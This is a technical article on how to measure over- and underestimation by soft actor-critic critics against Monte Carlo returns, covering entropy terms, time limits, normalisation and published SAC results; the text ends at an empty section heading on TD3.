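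The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per environment step, usually 1 for SAC. Raising it lets the agent learn more from each step, but Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2021) note in *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that doing so also increases overestimation.

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 random samples on a simple simulated task, Finger-spin, and then trained SAC for 25,000 to 100,000 updates without any new data. Rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1, so apart from entropy terms no true value can exceed 100 at γ = 0.99. The value estimates started at a reasonable level and then diverged upward, even for states and actions in the data. Runs with more of these updates took longer to start learning afterwards. Value estimates also diverged in ordinary training on humanoid-run,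 a running task for a simulated human figure, at a replay ratio of 32.

Taking the minimum of SAC's two critics did not prevent this divergence. Hussing and colleagues suspect that it begins with actions missing from the data, whose values the critics overestimate, and that the optimiser's momentum then amplifies the error. A penalty that kept the actor close to the stored actions made the divergence much smaller but did not eliminate it. The reduction supports the first part of this explanation. Scaling the output of the critic's last hidden layer to a fixed length eliminated the divergence in the test without new data.

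A likely reason, though this is an inference, is that taking the minimum of the two critics cannot remove an overestimate they share. The bias grows without limit only if the error also increases with the values, because a constant error produces a finite bias. In the example task, a next-state value that is always 1% too high leads to a learned value of 50,000, and an error slightly above 1.01% gives no finite value.

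Divergence and pessimism can affect the same algorithm. Hussing and colleagues found that on hopper-hop, at a replay ratio of 32, SAC with scaled critics learned better with one critic than with two. They take this as a sign that the minimum of the two critics was too pessimistic there. Using one critic helped in only a few tasks and made learning unstable in some others.

A higher replay ratio also shortens the critic's lag in environment steps, because 50,000 updates take only 2,500 steps at a ratio of 20. This reduces one source of underestimation, but the shift from taking the minimum of the two critics also reaches its full size in fewer steps. No source has isolated these two effects, and their balance may differ between tasks.

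## How is the bias measured against Monte Carlo returns?

The true action value is unknown, but it can be estimated in a simulator by taking the action, following the current policy, and adding up the discounted rewards. This sum is a Monte Carlo return, and for SAC it has to include the entropy terms. Subtracting the return from the critic's estimate for the same state and action gives a noisy estimate of the bias, and averaging many of these estimates removes most of the noise.

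### The procedure

1. Pause training and copy the actor, both critics and the temperature α. The bias belongs to one policy at one moment, so none of these may change during the measurement. Use a separate copy of the environment and keep the new data out of the replay buffer.
2. Choose where to start. Either reset the environment as usual, or put the simulator into a state stored in the replay buffer. Draw the action at random from the current policy, as in training. Test runs of SAC often take the policy's mean action instead, which amounts to a different policy with a different value.
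3. Follow the policy until the episode ends. At every step, record the state, the action, the reward and log π(a|s). Also record whether the episode really ended or only reached its time limit.
4. Compute the returns backwards. The return at the last step is its reward. For each earlier step t, Gₜ = rₜ + γ[Gₜ₊₁ − α log π(aₜ₊₁|sₜ₊₁)]. A single backward pass gives a return for every pair in the episode. If a time limit cut the episode off, discard the pairs near the end, because their returns lack most of the later rewards.
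5. Evaluate both live critics at each recorded pair and average their two outputs.
6. Subtract each return from the estimate for the same pair. Negative numbers mean underestimation.
7. Compute the mean and standard deviation of these differences, and divide both by the absolute value of the mean return.
8. Resume training, and repeat the measurement at fixed intervals and in several runs with different random seeds.

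The formula in step 4, like the soft action value, leaves out the log-probability of the action at step t. For DDPG and TD3, whose critics learn plain action values, setting α to zero gives the ordinary discounted return.

### A worked rollout

Suppose a simulated robot takes four steps and then falls, which ends the episode. The example uses α = 0.2 and sets γ to 0.9 so that the discounting is easy to see.

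| Step | Reward | log π of the action | Return | Critics | Critics' mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | not needed | 7.64 | 7.2 and 6.8 | 7.0 | −0.64 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 7.68 | 7.5 and 7.1 | 7.3 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 | 6.51 | 6.4 and 6.0 | 6.2 | −0.31 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 4.5 and 4.1 | 4.3 | +0.30 |

The return at step 3 is the final reward, 4. At step 2 it is 3 + 0.9 × (4 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 6.51, at step 1 it is 2 + 0.9 × (6.51 − 0.2 × 1.0) = 7.68, and at step 0 it is 1 + 0.9 × (7.68 − 0.2 × 1.5) = 7.64.

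The four differences average −0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Relative to the mean return of 6.46, the critics underestimate by 4.0% on average, and the standard deviation is 5.3%.

With the same critics and rollout, the result depends on how the returns and the estimate are defined. If the returns leave out the entropy terms, the average difference becomes −0.47, or 7.1% of the mean return. If the estimate is the smaller of the two critics' outputs rather than their mean, the average difference is −0.46, also 7.1%. Doing both gives an underestimate of 10%.

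The bias can be measured using the mean of the critics' outputs, which describes what the critics have learned, or the minimum, which SAC trains on. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports the mean. Its method, REDQ, is a version of SAC with ten critics and 20 updates per environment step. Hiraoka and colleagues, who replaced most of those critics with a technique that needs less computation, also report the mean.

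Papers on SAC are less clear about entropy. Chen and colleagues define the true value by the standard infinite-horizon discounted return and do not mention entropy terms, although their algorithm's targets include them. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) defines values with entropy terms but does not say whether the returns from its rollouts include them. To compare a new measurement with either paper's figures, a reader would first have to find out whether that paper's measured returns include entropy.

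### Stored states or fresh episodes

The protocols differ mainly in where the rollouts start. Fujimoto and colleagues started them from replay buffer states when they measured DDPG's overestimation. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2022) did the same in *Simultaneous Double Q-learning with Conservative Advantage Learning for Actor-Critic Methods*. Chen and colleagues ran fresh episodes from random initial states.

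| Source | Methods measured | Rollouts | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujimoto and colleagues | DDPG and variants with two critics | 1,000 episodes from stored states | Average over 10,000 states |
| Li and colleagues | DDPG, TD3 and others, but not SAC | From 1,000 stored states, every 100,000 iterations | Average over the same 1,000 states |
| Chen and colleagues | SAC, REDQ and variants | Fresh episodes from random initial states | At every pair visited |
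| Hiraoka and colleagues | SAC, REDQ and variants | Ten test episodes, every 1,000 steps on Hopper and 3,000 on other tasks | Critics' mean, compared with the test returns |

Starting a rollout from a stored state requires a simulator that can restore that state, including the position and speed of every joint, so it can't be done on most physical robots. Fresh episodes need only the reset that training already uses.

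A replay buffer contains states that older policies visited and the current policy may never reach again. Errors in those states can still matter because SAC's updates draw their states from the buffer, so starting from stored states measures the critics' bias where training uses them. Starting from fresh episodes measures the bias in states the current policy visits, which is what interested Chen and colleagues. The two measurements could differ considerably if, for example, the policy fell over constantly early in training and now walks well.

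Fujimoto and colleagues took the difference between the average estimate and the average return, so they did not need both values for the same state. This measures the mean bias, but if the 10,000 states and the 1,000 starting states are separate random draws, chance differences between them add noise. If true values vary between states with a standard deviation of 100, these differences alone add a standard error of about 3.3 to the measured bias. Li and colleagues avoided this error by using the same states for both averages.

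*Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* measures TD3's bias by comparing the average discounted return of 1,000 randomly initialised episodes with the critics' average estimate "on the 1000 sampled episodes". It is unclear from this wording whether the estimates cover only the first state of each episode or all of its states. A return summed from the start should be compared only with the estimate at the first state. In the worked rollout, the return from step 0 is 7.64, but the critics' estimates over the whole episode average 6.2. Comparing these would suggest an underestimate of 1.44, although the critics are only 0.64 too low at step 0.

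The protocols also differ in how many simulator steps they need. A thousand episodes of up to 1,000 steps can take a million steps for one measurement, as many as some training runs. Stopping each rollout after 500 steps would halve that and lose little at γ = 0.99, where later rewards carry only 0.7% of the total weight. Computing a return for every state-action pair along an episode takes far fewer steps, because 1,000 steps yield up to 1,000 returns. Hiraoka and colleagues reduced the number of extra steps further by reusing the test episodes they ran to measure the agent's performance.

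These papers did not settle on one protocol between 2018 and 2024. Hiraoka and colleagues reused Chen and colleagues' statistics, but a year later Li and colleagues still used a version of the 2018 method.

### What the mean, the standard deviation and the normalised bias tell

The mean of the differences gives the direction of the bias. It can be close to zero when large errors in opposite directions cancel, so Chen and colleagues added the standard deviation, which shows how uniform the bias is across state-action pairs. They argue the standard deviation is just as important as the mean.

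A bias that is the same everywhere does not change which action looks best, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver noted in their work on Double DQN. For example, if two actions in a state are truly worth 10 and 9, a critic that is 5 too low on both gives 5 and 4, and the better action still looks better. A critic that is 3 too low on the better action and correct on the other gives 7 and 9, so the worse action looks better, even though this critic has the smaller average bias (−1.5 against −5).

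The standard deviation along a rollout only partly measures this kind of error. The policy takes one action in each state it visits, so the differences never compare two actions in the same state. If a critic were 10 too low for every action in one state and 10 too high for every action in another, the standard deviation would be 10, yet the ranking of actions within each state would be correct. Such errors can still mislead the actor one step earlier, because an action that leads to the underestimated state looks worse than it is. Testing the ranking directly would require resetting the simulator to a single state, trying several actions there, and comparing the critics' estimates with the return from each.

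The size of the returns raises another problem. Returns can grow enormously as the policy improves, and a bias of −20 is serious when the mean return is 50 but minor when it is 400. Chen and colleagues therefore define the normalised bias:

normalised bias = (estimate − true value) / |mean true value under the current policy|

In this example, the normalised bias is −0.4 early in training and −0.05 later. Dividing by the absolute value of the mean return keeps the sign correct on tasks with negative rewards. If the mean return is −200 and the critic estimates −220, it underestimates by 20. Dividing this bias of −20 by 200 gives −0.1, while dividing it by −200 would give +0.1, which looks like overestimation.

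The denominator is the same for every state-action pair, so a single pair with a return near zero cannot produce a huge ratio. The ratio still becomes unstable if the mean return is near zero.

Normalising also makes it easier to compare methods that use different discount factors. Li and colleagues set γ = 0.98 for their own method, which halves the value of a steady reward compared with the usual 0.99. If the baselines used 0.99, their raw biases are on a scale about twice as large, so a smaller raw bias for the new method would not by itself show that its critics are more accurate. Dividing by the mean return removes most of this difference in scale, although the discount factor also affects how far errors compound.

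Some ways of reporting bias lose its sign. Hiraoka and colleagues say they use Chen and colleagues' statistics, but their printed formula takes the absolute value of the error, so an overestimate of 5 and an underestimate of 5 average to 5 instead of 0. Nauman and colleagues plot overestimation on a logarithmic scale, which ordinarily cannot show negative values. Neither the formula nor the plot shows how often critics are too low, so new studies should record the signed differences even if they also report their size.

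### When there is only one return per pair

SAC's policy samples its actions at random, so returns from the same state and action vary, and any single return may be far from the true value. Chen and colleagues' protocol has only one return for each state-action pair it scores, because a continuous-control episode practically never visits the same pair twice. One return per state is enough for a deterministic policy such as TD3's in a simulator without randomness, because every rollout from the same state gives the same rewards.

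For any pair, the measured difference has two parts:

estimate − return = (estimate − true value) − (return − true value)

The first part is the bias and the second is noise, which averages zero. The mean over many pairs is therefore still correct on average. The standard deviation is not, because the noise adds to it:

measured variance = variance of the bias + (average variance of a return) / k

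where k is the number of independent rollouts per pair. The table shows the effect when returns from the same pair have a standard deviation of 30. One made-up critic has a bias that varies across pairs with a standard deviation of 10, and another has exactly the same bias everywhere.

| Rollouts per pair | Measured, true value 10 | Measured, true value 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6 | 30.0 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 13.4 |
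| 20 | 12.0 | 6.7 |

With one rollout per state-action pair, the two critics are almost impossible to tell apart. The measurement can also rank two algorithms wrongly. If one policy occasionally falls and the other never does, the first has more variable returns and therefore a larger measured standard deviation of the bias, even if its critics' bias is equally uniform.

With k ≥ 2 rollouts per state-action pair, the variance among returns from the same pair gives the noise variance. Subtracting 1/k of it from the variance of the measured bias leaves the variance of the true bias. In the table's second row, that is 280 − 180 = 100, which recovers the true standard deviation of 10. Nauman and colleagues estimate each true value with five samples, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of 2.2, but the rest remains unless it is subtracted this way.

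Repeating rollouts from the same pair is less useful for estimating the mean bias. In the example above, one rollout from each of 1,000 independently chosen pairs gives the mean bias with a standard error of 1.0. Five rollouts from each of 200 pairs take the same compute but give a standard error of 1.2. A study that needs only the direction of the bias should therefore use as many different pairs as its compute allows, but one that reports how uniform the bias is needs at least two rollouts from some pairs.

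Pairs from the same episode give much less information about the bias than pairs from separate episodes, because neighbouring returns share most of their rewards. If the randomness in the rewards is independent from step to step and γ = 0.99, averaging 1,000 consecutive returns reduces the noise only about as much as averaging five or six independent ones. With the same noise of 30, one episode gives the mean bias to within about 13, and ten episodes to within about 4. A bias of −5 would be hidden by the noise in one episode and barely detectable in ten, even though ten episodes contain 10,000 scored pairs.

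## What can make the measurement misleading?

A sound measurement gives a bias of zero when the critic is exact. Several common protocols do not, because they compare the critic with a return it was not trained to predict, or because they sample the wrong states or actions. The false bias they introduce can be larger than the real one and can have either sign.

### Returns that leave out entropy

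SAC's critics learn soft values, so subtracting a return made only of rewards leaves a gap even if the critic is exact. If the policy has the same entropy H at every step, the gap is

false gap = αHγ/(1 − γ)

With α = 0.2, γ = 0.99 and H = −6, the usual target entropy for a robot with six action dimensions, the gap is −119. In the earlier example task, where the reward is 5 per step and the discounted rewards sum to 500, an exact critic would seem to underestimate by 24%. If the policy instead spreads its actions almost evenly between −1 and 1 in all six dimensions, its entropy is about +4.16 and the gap is +82.

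The gap also changes during training. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) note in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* that the official SAC code starts α at 1 and that α typically falls to a small value as the policy becomes less random. The table shows an exact critic over a made-up run of this kind.

| Point in training | α | Entropy per step | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | +4.16 | +412 |
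| Early | 0.2 | +4.16 | +82 |
| Middle | 0.2 | −6 | −119 |
| Late | 0.02 | −6 | −12 |

A plot of this run would show overestimation, then underestimation, then a recovery, even though the critic was right throughout. Saglam and colleagues saw early overestimation turn into underestimation in TD3, which has no entropy terms, so the shape of a curve is not enough to tell a real bias from this false one.

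Yu and colleagues use a chain of five positions to show how much soft values can differ from rewards. The agent starts at one end, loses 0.05 at each step, and finishes the episode by reaching the other end. With α fixed at 0.2, a random policy earns an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, which outweighs the penalty. SAC therefore avoided the far end of the chain, and its value estimates kept rising. A uniformly random policy almost never finishes the episode, so its discounted reward is about −5 while its soft value is about +8.7. An exact critic would therefore seem to overestimate by 13.7 if it were compared with rewards alone.

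Yu and colleagues call this effect reward inflation, because entropy changes the reward at every step until the episode ends. The size of the false gap therefore varies across states. With α = 0.2 and H = −6, the gap is −119 where the robot will keep walking, but −47 where it will fall 50 steps later. The mismatch therefore shifts the mean of the measured bias and raises its standard deviation.

The gap can differ between actions, so subtracting a constant does not remove it in general. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which one action leads to a state where a narrow range of next actions earns +1 and all others earn −20. A second action leads to a state where every action earns −1. With α = 1, the soft values of the two actions are −0.603 and −0.304, so the worse action looks better. Counting only rewards, the same policy gets about +0.99 and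 −0.99. Compared with these returns, an exact soft critic would appear to be 1.59 too low on the first action and 0.69 too high on the second.

Comparing SAC's critic with reward-only returns measures how well its values reflect the task, not its estimation error. Yu and colleagues tested a variant, SACLite, that keeps entropy in the actor's objective but drops it from the critics' targets. On four MuJoCo locomotion tasks, SAC and SACLite earned almost the same returns. The reward-only return is the correct comparison for SACLite, so two algorithms that perform about equally well can need different reference values.

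The mismatch can also affect training. *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021) uses the difference between observed returns and critic estimates to adjust how pessimistic the targets are. The paper defines the return by rewards alone, but the main critic it adjusts learns entropy-augmented values. Code that followed this definition literally would push an exact critic away from the values it should learn.

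### Mistakes in the entropy terms

Adding the entropy terms to the return, starting one step after the action being scored, fixes this. The starting step is easy to get wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes the entropy of the current action in its definition of the soft action value but not in its Bellman equation. The difference is αH, or −1.2 with the settings above, which is small compared with −119. At the start of the made-up run, with α = 1, the difference is +4.16.

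Kleuker and colleagues compute soft returns that start at the right step. They use the entropy itself instead of −log π for the single action taken, which removes the noise that one-sample entropy terms add. For a six-dimensional Gaussian policy, that noise has a standard deviation of about 2.4 per return at α = 0.2 and about 12 at α = 1. Averaging −log π over several sampled actions at each state, as Łyskawa and colleagues do in training, reduces the noise without changing the expected return.

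Measurement code that calculates the log-probabilities itself can also leave out the effect of the tanh function. SAC draws each action from a Gaussian and then applies tanh to keep it within the allowed range, which changes the probability density. If the Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each of six dimensions, the entropy is 8.5 before tanh and 4.0 after it. Using the first figure makes the returns about 89 too high at α = 0.2, so an accurate critic seems to underestimate by that much. Reusing the log-probability function from the training code avoids the problem.

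### Time limits and discounts

The critic's estimate includes rewards that the rollout never collects if training bootstraps through the 1,000-step limit of the simulated walking tasks. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this bootstrapping "standard off-policy practice".

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 per step and never ends, but each episode is cut off after 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, the true value of every state is 100, ignoring entropy. The return from the first step is almost exactly 100, but the return from the last step is 1. The returns average 90.1 over the visited states, so an exact critic appears to overestimate by 9.9, or 11%. A critic whose values are 10% too low would appear almost unbiased. If the reward were −1 per step, an exact critic would appear to underestimate by 11%.

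The cut-off also distorts the measured spread. In this example, even an exact critic's differences have a standard deviation of 19.9, or 22% of the mean return. Chen and colleagues scored every pair visited but do not state in their paper how they treated pairs close to the time limit.

The size of this error depends on how often episodes reach the limit. *Learning to Locomote* notes that Ant, Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid also have a natural ending condition. A poor hopping policy falls early, so its returns are complete. As it improves, more of its episodes reach the limit, and the false overestimate grows during training. HalfCheetah has no such condition, so the error is present from the start.

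There are three ways to remove it:

- **Drop late states.** At γ = 0.99, a return with at least 459 steps remaining is within 1% of the full value when rewards are steady. Keeping only these pairs discards almost half of a 1,000-step episode. Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, use at most the first 200 states of each episode, which makes the error about 0.03% or less with steady rewards. A fixed cut-off like this also treats every episode alike. Discarding late states only from the episodes that reached the limit would give too much weight to states just before a fall.
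- **Roll on past the limit.** Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, calculate how many extra steps keep the error below a tolerance τ when no reward exceeds r_max in size: ln(τ(1 − γ)/r_max)/ln γ. With τ = 1, r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 459 extra steps. For SAC, r_max also has to cover the entropy terms. *Gym-ANM* (2021), a set of simulated electricity-network tasks, applies the same bound and uses 3,000-step rollouts to keep the error below 0.01.
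- **Add a correction.** Pardo and colleagues write the value of a state as the return up to the limit plus γᵐ times the value of the final state, where m is the number of steps remaining. The final state's true value is unknown, so the measurement has to use the critic's own estimate (for SAC, including that state's entropy). This hides part of the bias. If the critic is 20 too low everywhere, the average measured over a 1,000-step episode is −18.

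The first method needs no change to the simulator, and the second gives the most usable pairs. Continuing an episode past step 1,000 is safe only if the policy still behaves normally there. Pardo and colleagues trained a Hopper agent on 200-step episodes, bootstrapping at the time limit, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. But agents that knew how much time remained and learned to maximise reward within the limit jumped forward and fell at the end.

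If the time limit is part of the task, a return that stops at the limit is correct, but the critic needs the remaining time as an input. On a pole-balancing task, Pardo and colleagues found that PPO without this input learned a roughly constant value, although the true value fell as the limit approached. *Gymnasium* (2024), a standard software interface for reinforcement learning tasks, therefore reports "termination", which depends on the state, separately from "truncation", which depends on time.

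The measurement can also mislead if the Monte Carlo returns use a different discount factor from the critics. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026), a study of SAC for heating and cooling buildings, found that the simulator passed its own discount of 0.9 to the learning code, which multiplied it by γ = 0.99, so the critics learned with a discount of 0.891. A steady reward of 1 per step is worth 9.2 at that discount and 100 at 0.99, so returns computed with γ = 0.99 would make an exact critic appear 91% too low.

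### Which states and actions the measurement uses

The measured bias can be positive in states from the replay buffer and negative in states from fresh episodes. Suppose the critics' estimates are 15 too high in the 70% of stored states that only older policies reached, and 5 too low in the other 30%, which the current policy still visits. Rollouts from stored states would then show an average bias of +9 and fresh episodes would show −5, each correct for the states it covers.

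*Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports bias only at the initial state-action pairs of episodes. A simulated robot usually starts each episode in nearly the same posture, so bias measured there is weak evidence of the critic's errors once the robot is walking. The 200 states used by Duan and colleagues cover more of an episode, but still mostly its early part.

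The choice of first action also affects the measured bias. An action stored in the buffer was chosen by an older policy, so it gives weak evidence of how the current actor exploits the current critics' errors. In the earlier example with three equally good actions and independent critics, the choice of action alone changes the measured bias by about 7 if σ = 10. The measurement should sample the first action from the current policy, unless its purpose is to test the critics on stored data.

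Measuring returns with the policy's mean action at every step causes two errors, which can work in opposite directions. First, the mean action often earns more reward than random samples do. If it earns 5 per step and the sampled policy earns 4.75, the return is 500 instead of 475, and an exact critic of plain (entropy-free) values would seem 5% too low. Second, a Gaussian density is highest at its mean. If the code computes −log π at the mean action, the result is 3 too low at each step for six dimensions (ignoring the tanh correction). At α = 0.2, this makes the return 59 too low and the critic seem too high. Researchers who reuse test episodes should check how those episodes choose actions. Duan and colleagues' performance tests, for example, omitted exploration noise.

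### One critic, the mean or the minimum

For the same networks, reporting the minimum of the critics' estimates gives a lower signed bias than reporting their mean, and the difference grows with the number of critics. If the critics' errors are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, the minimum of two is on average 5.6 below their mean, and the minimum of ten is 15.4 below. Comparing SAC's minimum with the mean of a larger group of critics would therefore make the larger group appear to underestimate less, even if all the critics were equally accurate.

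*Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reads out the value from only one critic. On average, this gives the same result as the mean of the two critics if they are interchangeable, as they are in SAC. They are not interchangeable in TD3, because the actor maximizes only the first critic and so favours actions whose values that critic overestimates. The first critic's estimates therefore tend to be higher than the second's at the actions the policy takes.

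The mean is the best default for comparing algorithms, but reporting both takes no additional simulation.

### Noise in the returns

Noise in single returns raises the measured standard deviation of the bias. Chen and colleagues found a standard deviation close to zero for REDQ during most of training, and a much larger one for SAC with 20 updates per step. Noise could explain part of SAC's larger figure, especially if its policy sometimes fell and sometimes did not, but not REDQ's low one.

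Error bars that treat pairs from one episode as independent are too narrow. In the earlier example with ten 1,000-step episodes, the standard error would come out as 0.3 instead of about 4. Averaging the differences within each episode first, then calculating the standard error across episodes, corrects this. *High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions* (2018) describes a method that keeps sampling returns until the confidence interval is narrow enough.

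Averaging over pairs also gives long episodes more weight. If nine episodes end in a fall after 50 steps and one lasts 1,000 steps, the long one supplies 69% of the pairs, so the average mostly describes the one episode that went well. Averaging within each episode first gives all episodes equal weight but measures a different quantity, so a paper should state which average it used.

### Dividing by a return near zero

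Normalised bias is unstable when the mean return is near zero. Its curve can therefore spike as a policy's mean return goes from negative to positive, even if the critic has not changed.

Duan and colleagues divide the bias by the true value. For a version of SAC with one critic and no minimum, they report a relative bias of +944% on Walker2d, with a standard deviation of 684 percentage points over five runs. This version's final return was 2,176, compared with 5,878 for standard SAC. The overestimation was evidently severe, but a low true value also inflates the percentage, so the figure does not give the size of the error in units of reward.

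Adding entropy to the returns can also bring their mean close to zero, which inflates the normalised bias. If the reward is 1.2 per step and the entropy term is −1.2 per step, the reward-only value is 120 and the soft value is 1.2. A critic that is 5 too low then has a normalised bias of −417%. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the soft bias by the absolute mean of the reward-only return, provided that mean is well away from zero. They should state that they have done this, and also plot the raw bias and the mean return.

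### What a paper must report

Running the measurement on a task with a known value exposes most coding errors. For example, if the reward is 1 at every step, episodes never end, and the policy has fixed entropy H, the soft action value at γ = 0.99 is 100 + 99αH. When this number replaces the critic's output, the code should report a bias of about zero. If it doesn't, the protocol has an error.

To make a bias curve interpretable, its authors need to report:

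- whether the returns include entropy, from which step, and with which value of α;
- the discount factor used for training and for the returns, including any discount the environment applies;
- whether training bootstraps at time limits, and how the measurement handles pairs near the limit;
- where rollouts start, and whether the average covers only those states or every state visited;
- whether the first action comes from the buffer or the current policy, and whether later actions are samples or means;
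- whether the estimate is one critic, the mean or the minimum, and whether it comes from live or target networks;
- the signed bias in raw units, the mean return, and the denominator of any normalised figure;
- the number of episodes and of rollouts per pair, and whether the standard deviation still includes return noise;
- the number of training runs, and whether the error bars describe variation between runs, episodes or individual pairs.

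## Does soft actor-critic underestimate in practice?

On standard simulated walking tasks, SAC's critics usually end up underestimating action values somewhat. In the most detailed measurements, the bias is between −1% and −10% late in training, but missing entropy terms could account for all of it. When SAC makes many updates per environment step, its bias fluctuates instead. Much of the remaining evidence concerns TD3, which also takes the minimum of two critics but has a deterministic policy and no entropy terms.

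### SAC late in training

In 2020, Duan and colleagues trained SAC five times on each of four MuJoCo tasks. Every 20,000 iterations they ran ten episodes and compared the estimates with the discounted returns, using at most the first 200 states of each episode. They divided the bias by the true value and averaged the result over iterations 1.5 million to 3 million. They did the same for a version of SAC with one critic and no minimum. The ± figures are one standard deviation across runs.

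| Task | Action dimensions | SAC, two critics | SAC, one critic | α that would explain SAC's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17 | −10.16% ± 1.37 | +15.85% ± 1.06 | 0.054 |
| Ant | 8 | −4.07% ± 0.66 | +9.24% ± 5.74 | 0.040 |
| Walker2d | 6 | −1.45% ± 1.06 | +943.80% ± 683.94 | 0.014 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | −0.99% ± 0.66 | +1.56% ± 1.67 | 0.029 |

The bias was negative on all four tasks with two critics and positive on all four with one. The negative bias is unlikely to be due to chance, since even the HalfCheetah estimate is more than three standard errors from zero.

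The bias table leaves out a fifth task, an inverted double pendulum, because the policy became good there before the critic had converged. Underestimation caused by the critic lagging behind the policy would be clearest on such a task, so the table may understate it.

The measured returns may also leave out entropy. Duan and colleagues include entropy in their definition of soft returns, but they describe the measured true value only as the "average actual discounted return". If that return includes only rewards, even an exact critic would appear to underestimate. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives the temperature α at which the missing entropy alone would produce SAC's measured bias.

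On Humanoid, SAC's final return of 9,019 over 1,000 steps corresponds to a true value of about 902 at γ = 0.99, so a bias of −10.16% is about −92. With 17 action dimensions and a policy at the standard target entropy, the missing entropy terms create a false gap of −1,683α, so α = 0.054 is enough to produce the whole bias. This calculation is rough and assumes unscaled rewards. But α typically falls to a small value during training, so the missing terms could explain every negative number in the SAC column.

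The measured underestimation is also largest on the tasks with the most action dimensions, where the false gap would tend to be largest too. This pattern does not settle the question, because critics may also make larger errors on those tasks.

The comparison between one and two critics is more reliable. Missing entropy terms would lower both figures when the policy's entropy is negative, so they cannot explain why the single critic overestimated, and its true bias would be even higher.

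Duan and colleagues also tested a variant with two actors and two critics, in which each critic's target uses the other critic's estimate instead of the minimum of the two. Its bias was −16.68% on Ant and −12.84% on Walker2d, more negative than standard SAC's. Something other than the minimum can therefore make the measured bias negative.

Fujimoto and colleagues measured the deterministic version of that scheme on Walker2d in 2018 and still found overestimation. They started their rollouts from stored states and trained for a million steps, while the 2020 figures come from the early part of fresh episodes later in training. Both the algorithm and the protocol changed, so the disagreement has no single obvious cause.

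These results also come from an unusually strong SAC agent. Its networks had five hidden layers of 256 units, and several learner processes trained them in parallel. It reached a final return of 7,856 on Ant and 17,300 on HalfCheetah. The SAC baseline that Li and colleagues trained for three million steps had two hidden layers and reached 4,186 and 12,386. Bias depends on the policy and the networks, so the percentages may not carry over to a more typical implementation.

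### SAC with many updates per step

Chen and colleagues measured SAC earlier in training and at a much higher replay ratio. On Ant, they compared three algorithms that each made 20 critic updates per environment step, with five random seeds:

- **SAC-20**, which is SAC with the replay ratio raised from 1 to 20;
- **AVG**, which trains an ensemble of critics on the average of all their estimates, with no minimum;
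- **REDQ**, which has ten critics and takes the minimum of two chosen at random.

REDQ had a small, nearly constant underestimate for most of training, and its bias was almost the same across state-action pairs. SAC-20's average bias fluctuated and differed considerably between seeds, and its bias varied widely across pairs. AVG's bias was more even than SAC-20's, and AVG learned much better on Ant and Humanoid.

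AVG's average bias was slightly closer to zero than REDQ's on Ant, and SAC-20's was a bit closer than REDQ's on Humanoid. These averages don't show how much SAC-20's bias fluctuated during training.

A separate experiment on Ant varied the replay ratio. As SAC's updates per step increased from 1 to 5, 10 and 20, the mean and standard deviation of its bias became larger and less stable. SAC's return improved slightly at 5 and 10 updates but was much worse at 20. REDQ's bias hardly changed, and its return was best at 20.

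The actor contributes to the instability. In the main comparison, every algorithm updated its actor only once per environment step. When Chen and colleagues updated SAC-20's actor 20 times per step, as often as its critics, the bias became larger, more uneven and less stable, and returns fell on all four tasks they tested. This is expected if the actor exploits the critics' errors, because more updates give it more chances to move towards an overestimated action before new data corrects the estimate.

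All runs began with 5,000 random transitions, because a high replay ratio on very little data could make SAC-20 diverge completely.

The results on Ant cover only the first 300,000 environment steps, by which point ordinary SAC had reached a return of about 2,485. They therefore provide little evidence about the period in which Duan and colleagues found steady underestimation. Chen and colleagues do not mention entropy in their returns, but SAC-20 and REDQ use the same entropy bonuses. Missing entropy terms are therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two algorithms, unless α or the policy's entropy behaved very differently in each.

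### SAC with discrete actions

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, examined a version of SAC for Atari games. Its actor gives a probability to each action, so the next state's value can be averaged exactly over all actions instead of estimated from one sample. They trained it on Frostbite for two million steps and on MsPacman for five million, with three seeds.

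With two critics, the estimates stayed below the true values on both games. A single critic gave overestimates, as in the continuous-action results.

Leaving entropy out of the Monte Carlo returns could not have caused this underestimation. With discrete actions, every probability is at most 1, so −log π and the entropy are never negative. An exact soft critic would therefore appear to overestimate when compared with returns that count only reward. The usual target entropy is 0.98 times the natural logarithm of the number of actions, or 2.83 for a game with 18 actions. If Zhou and colleagues left entropy out, the real underestimation with two critics was larger than they measured, and some of the overestimation with one critic may have come from the omission.

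The high target entropy may also help explain the negative sign. A policy near that target chooses almost uniformly, so it can do little to favour actions with overestimated values. This resembles the one-action row of the table in the earlier made-up example, where the full downward shift from taking the minimum remains. This explanation is an inference, because the experiment did not vary the target entropy.

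The size of the shift depends on whether the code takes the minimum before or after averaging over actions, and the paper writes the target both ways. Suppose two actions are equally likely, one critic values them at 10 and 8, and the other at 8 and 10. Averaging each critic over the actions and then taking the minimum gives 9. Taking the minimum for each action and then averaging gives 8, so two discrete versions of SAC can have different biases even if both use the minimum of two critics.

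### What TD3 adds

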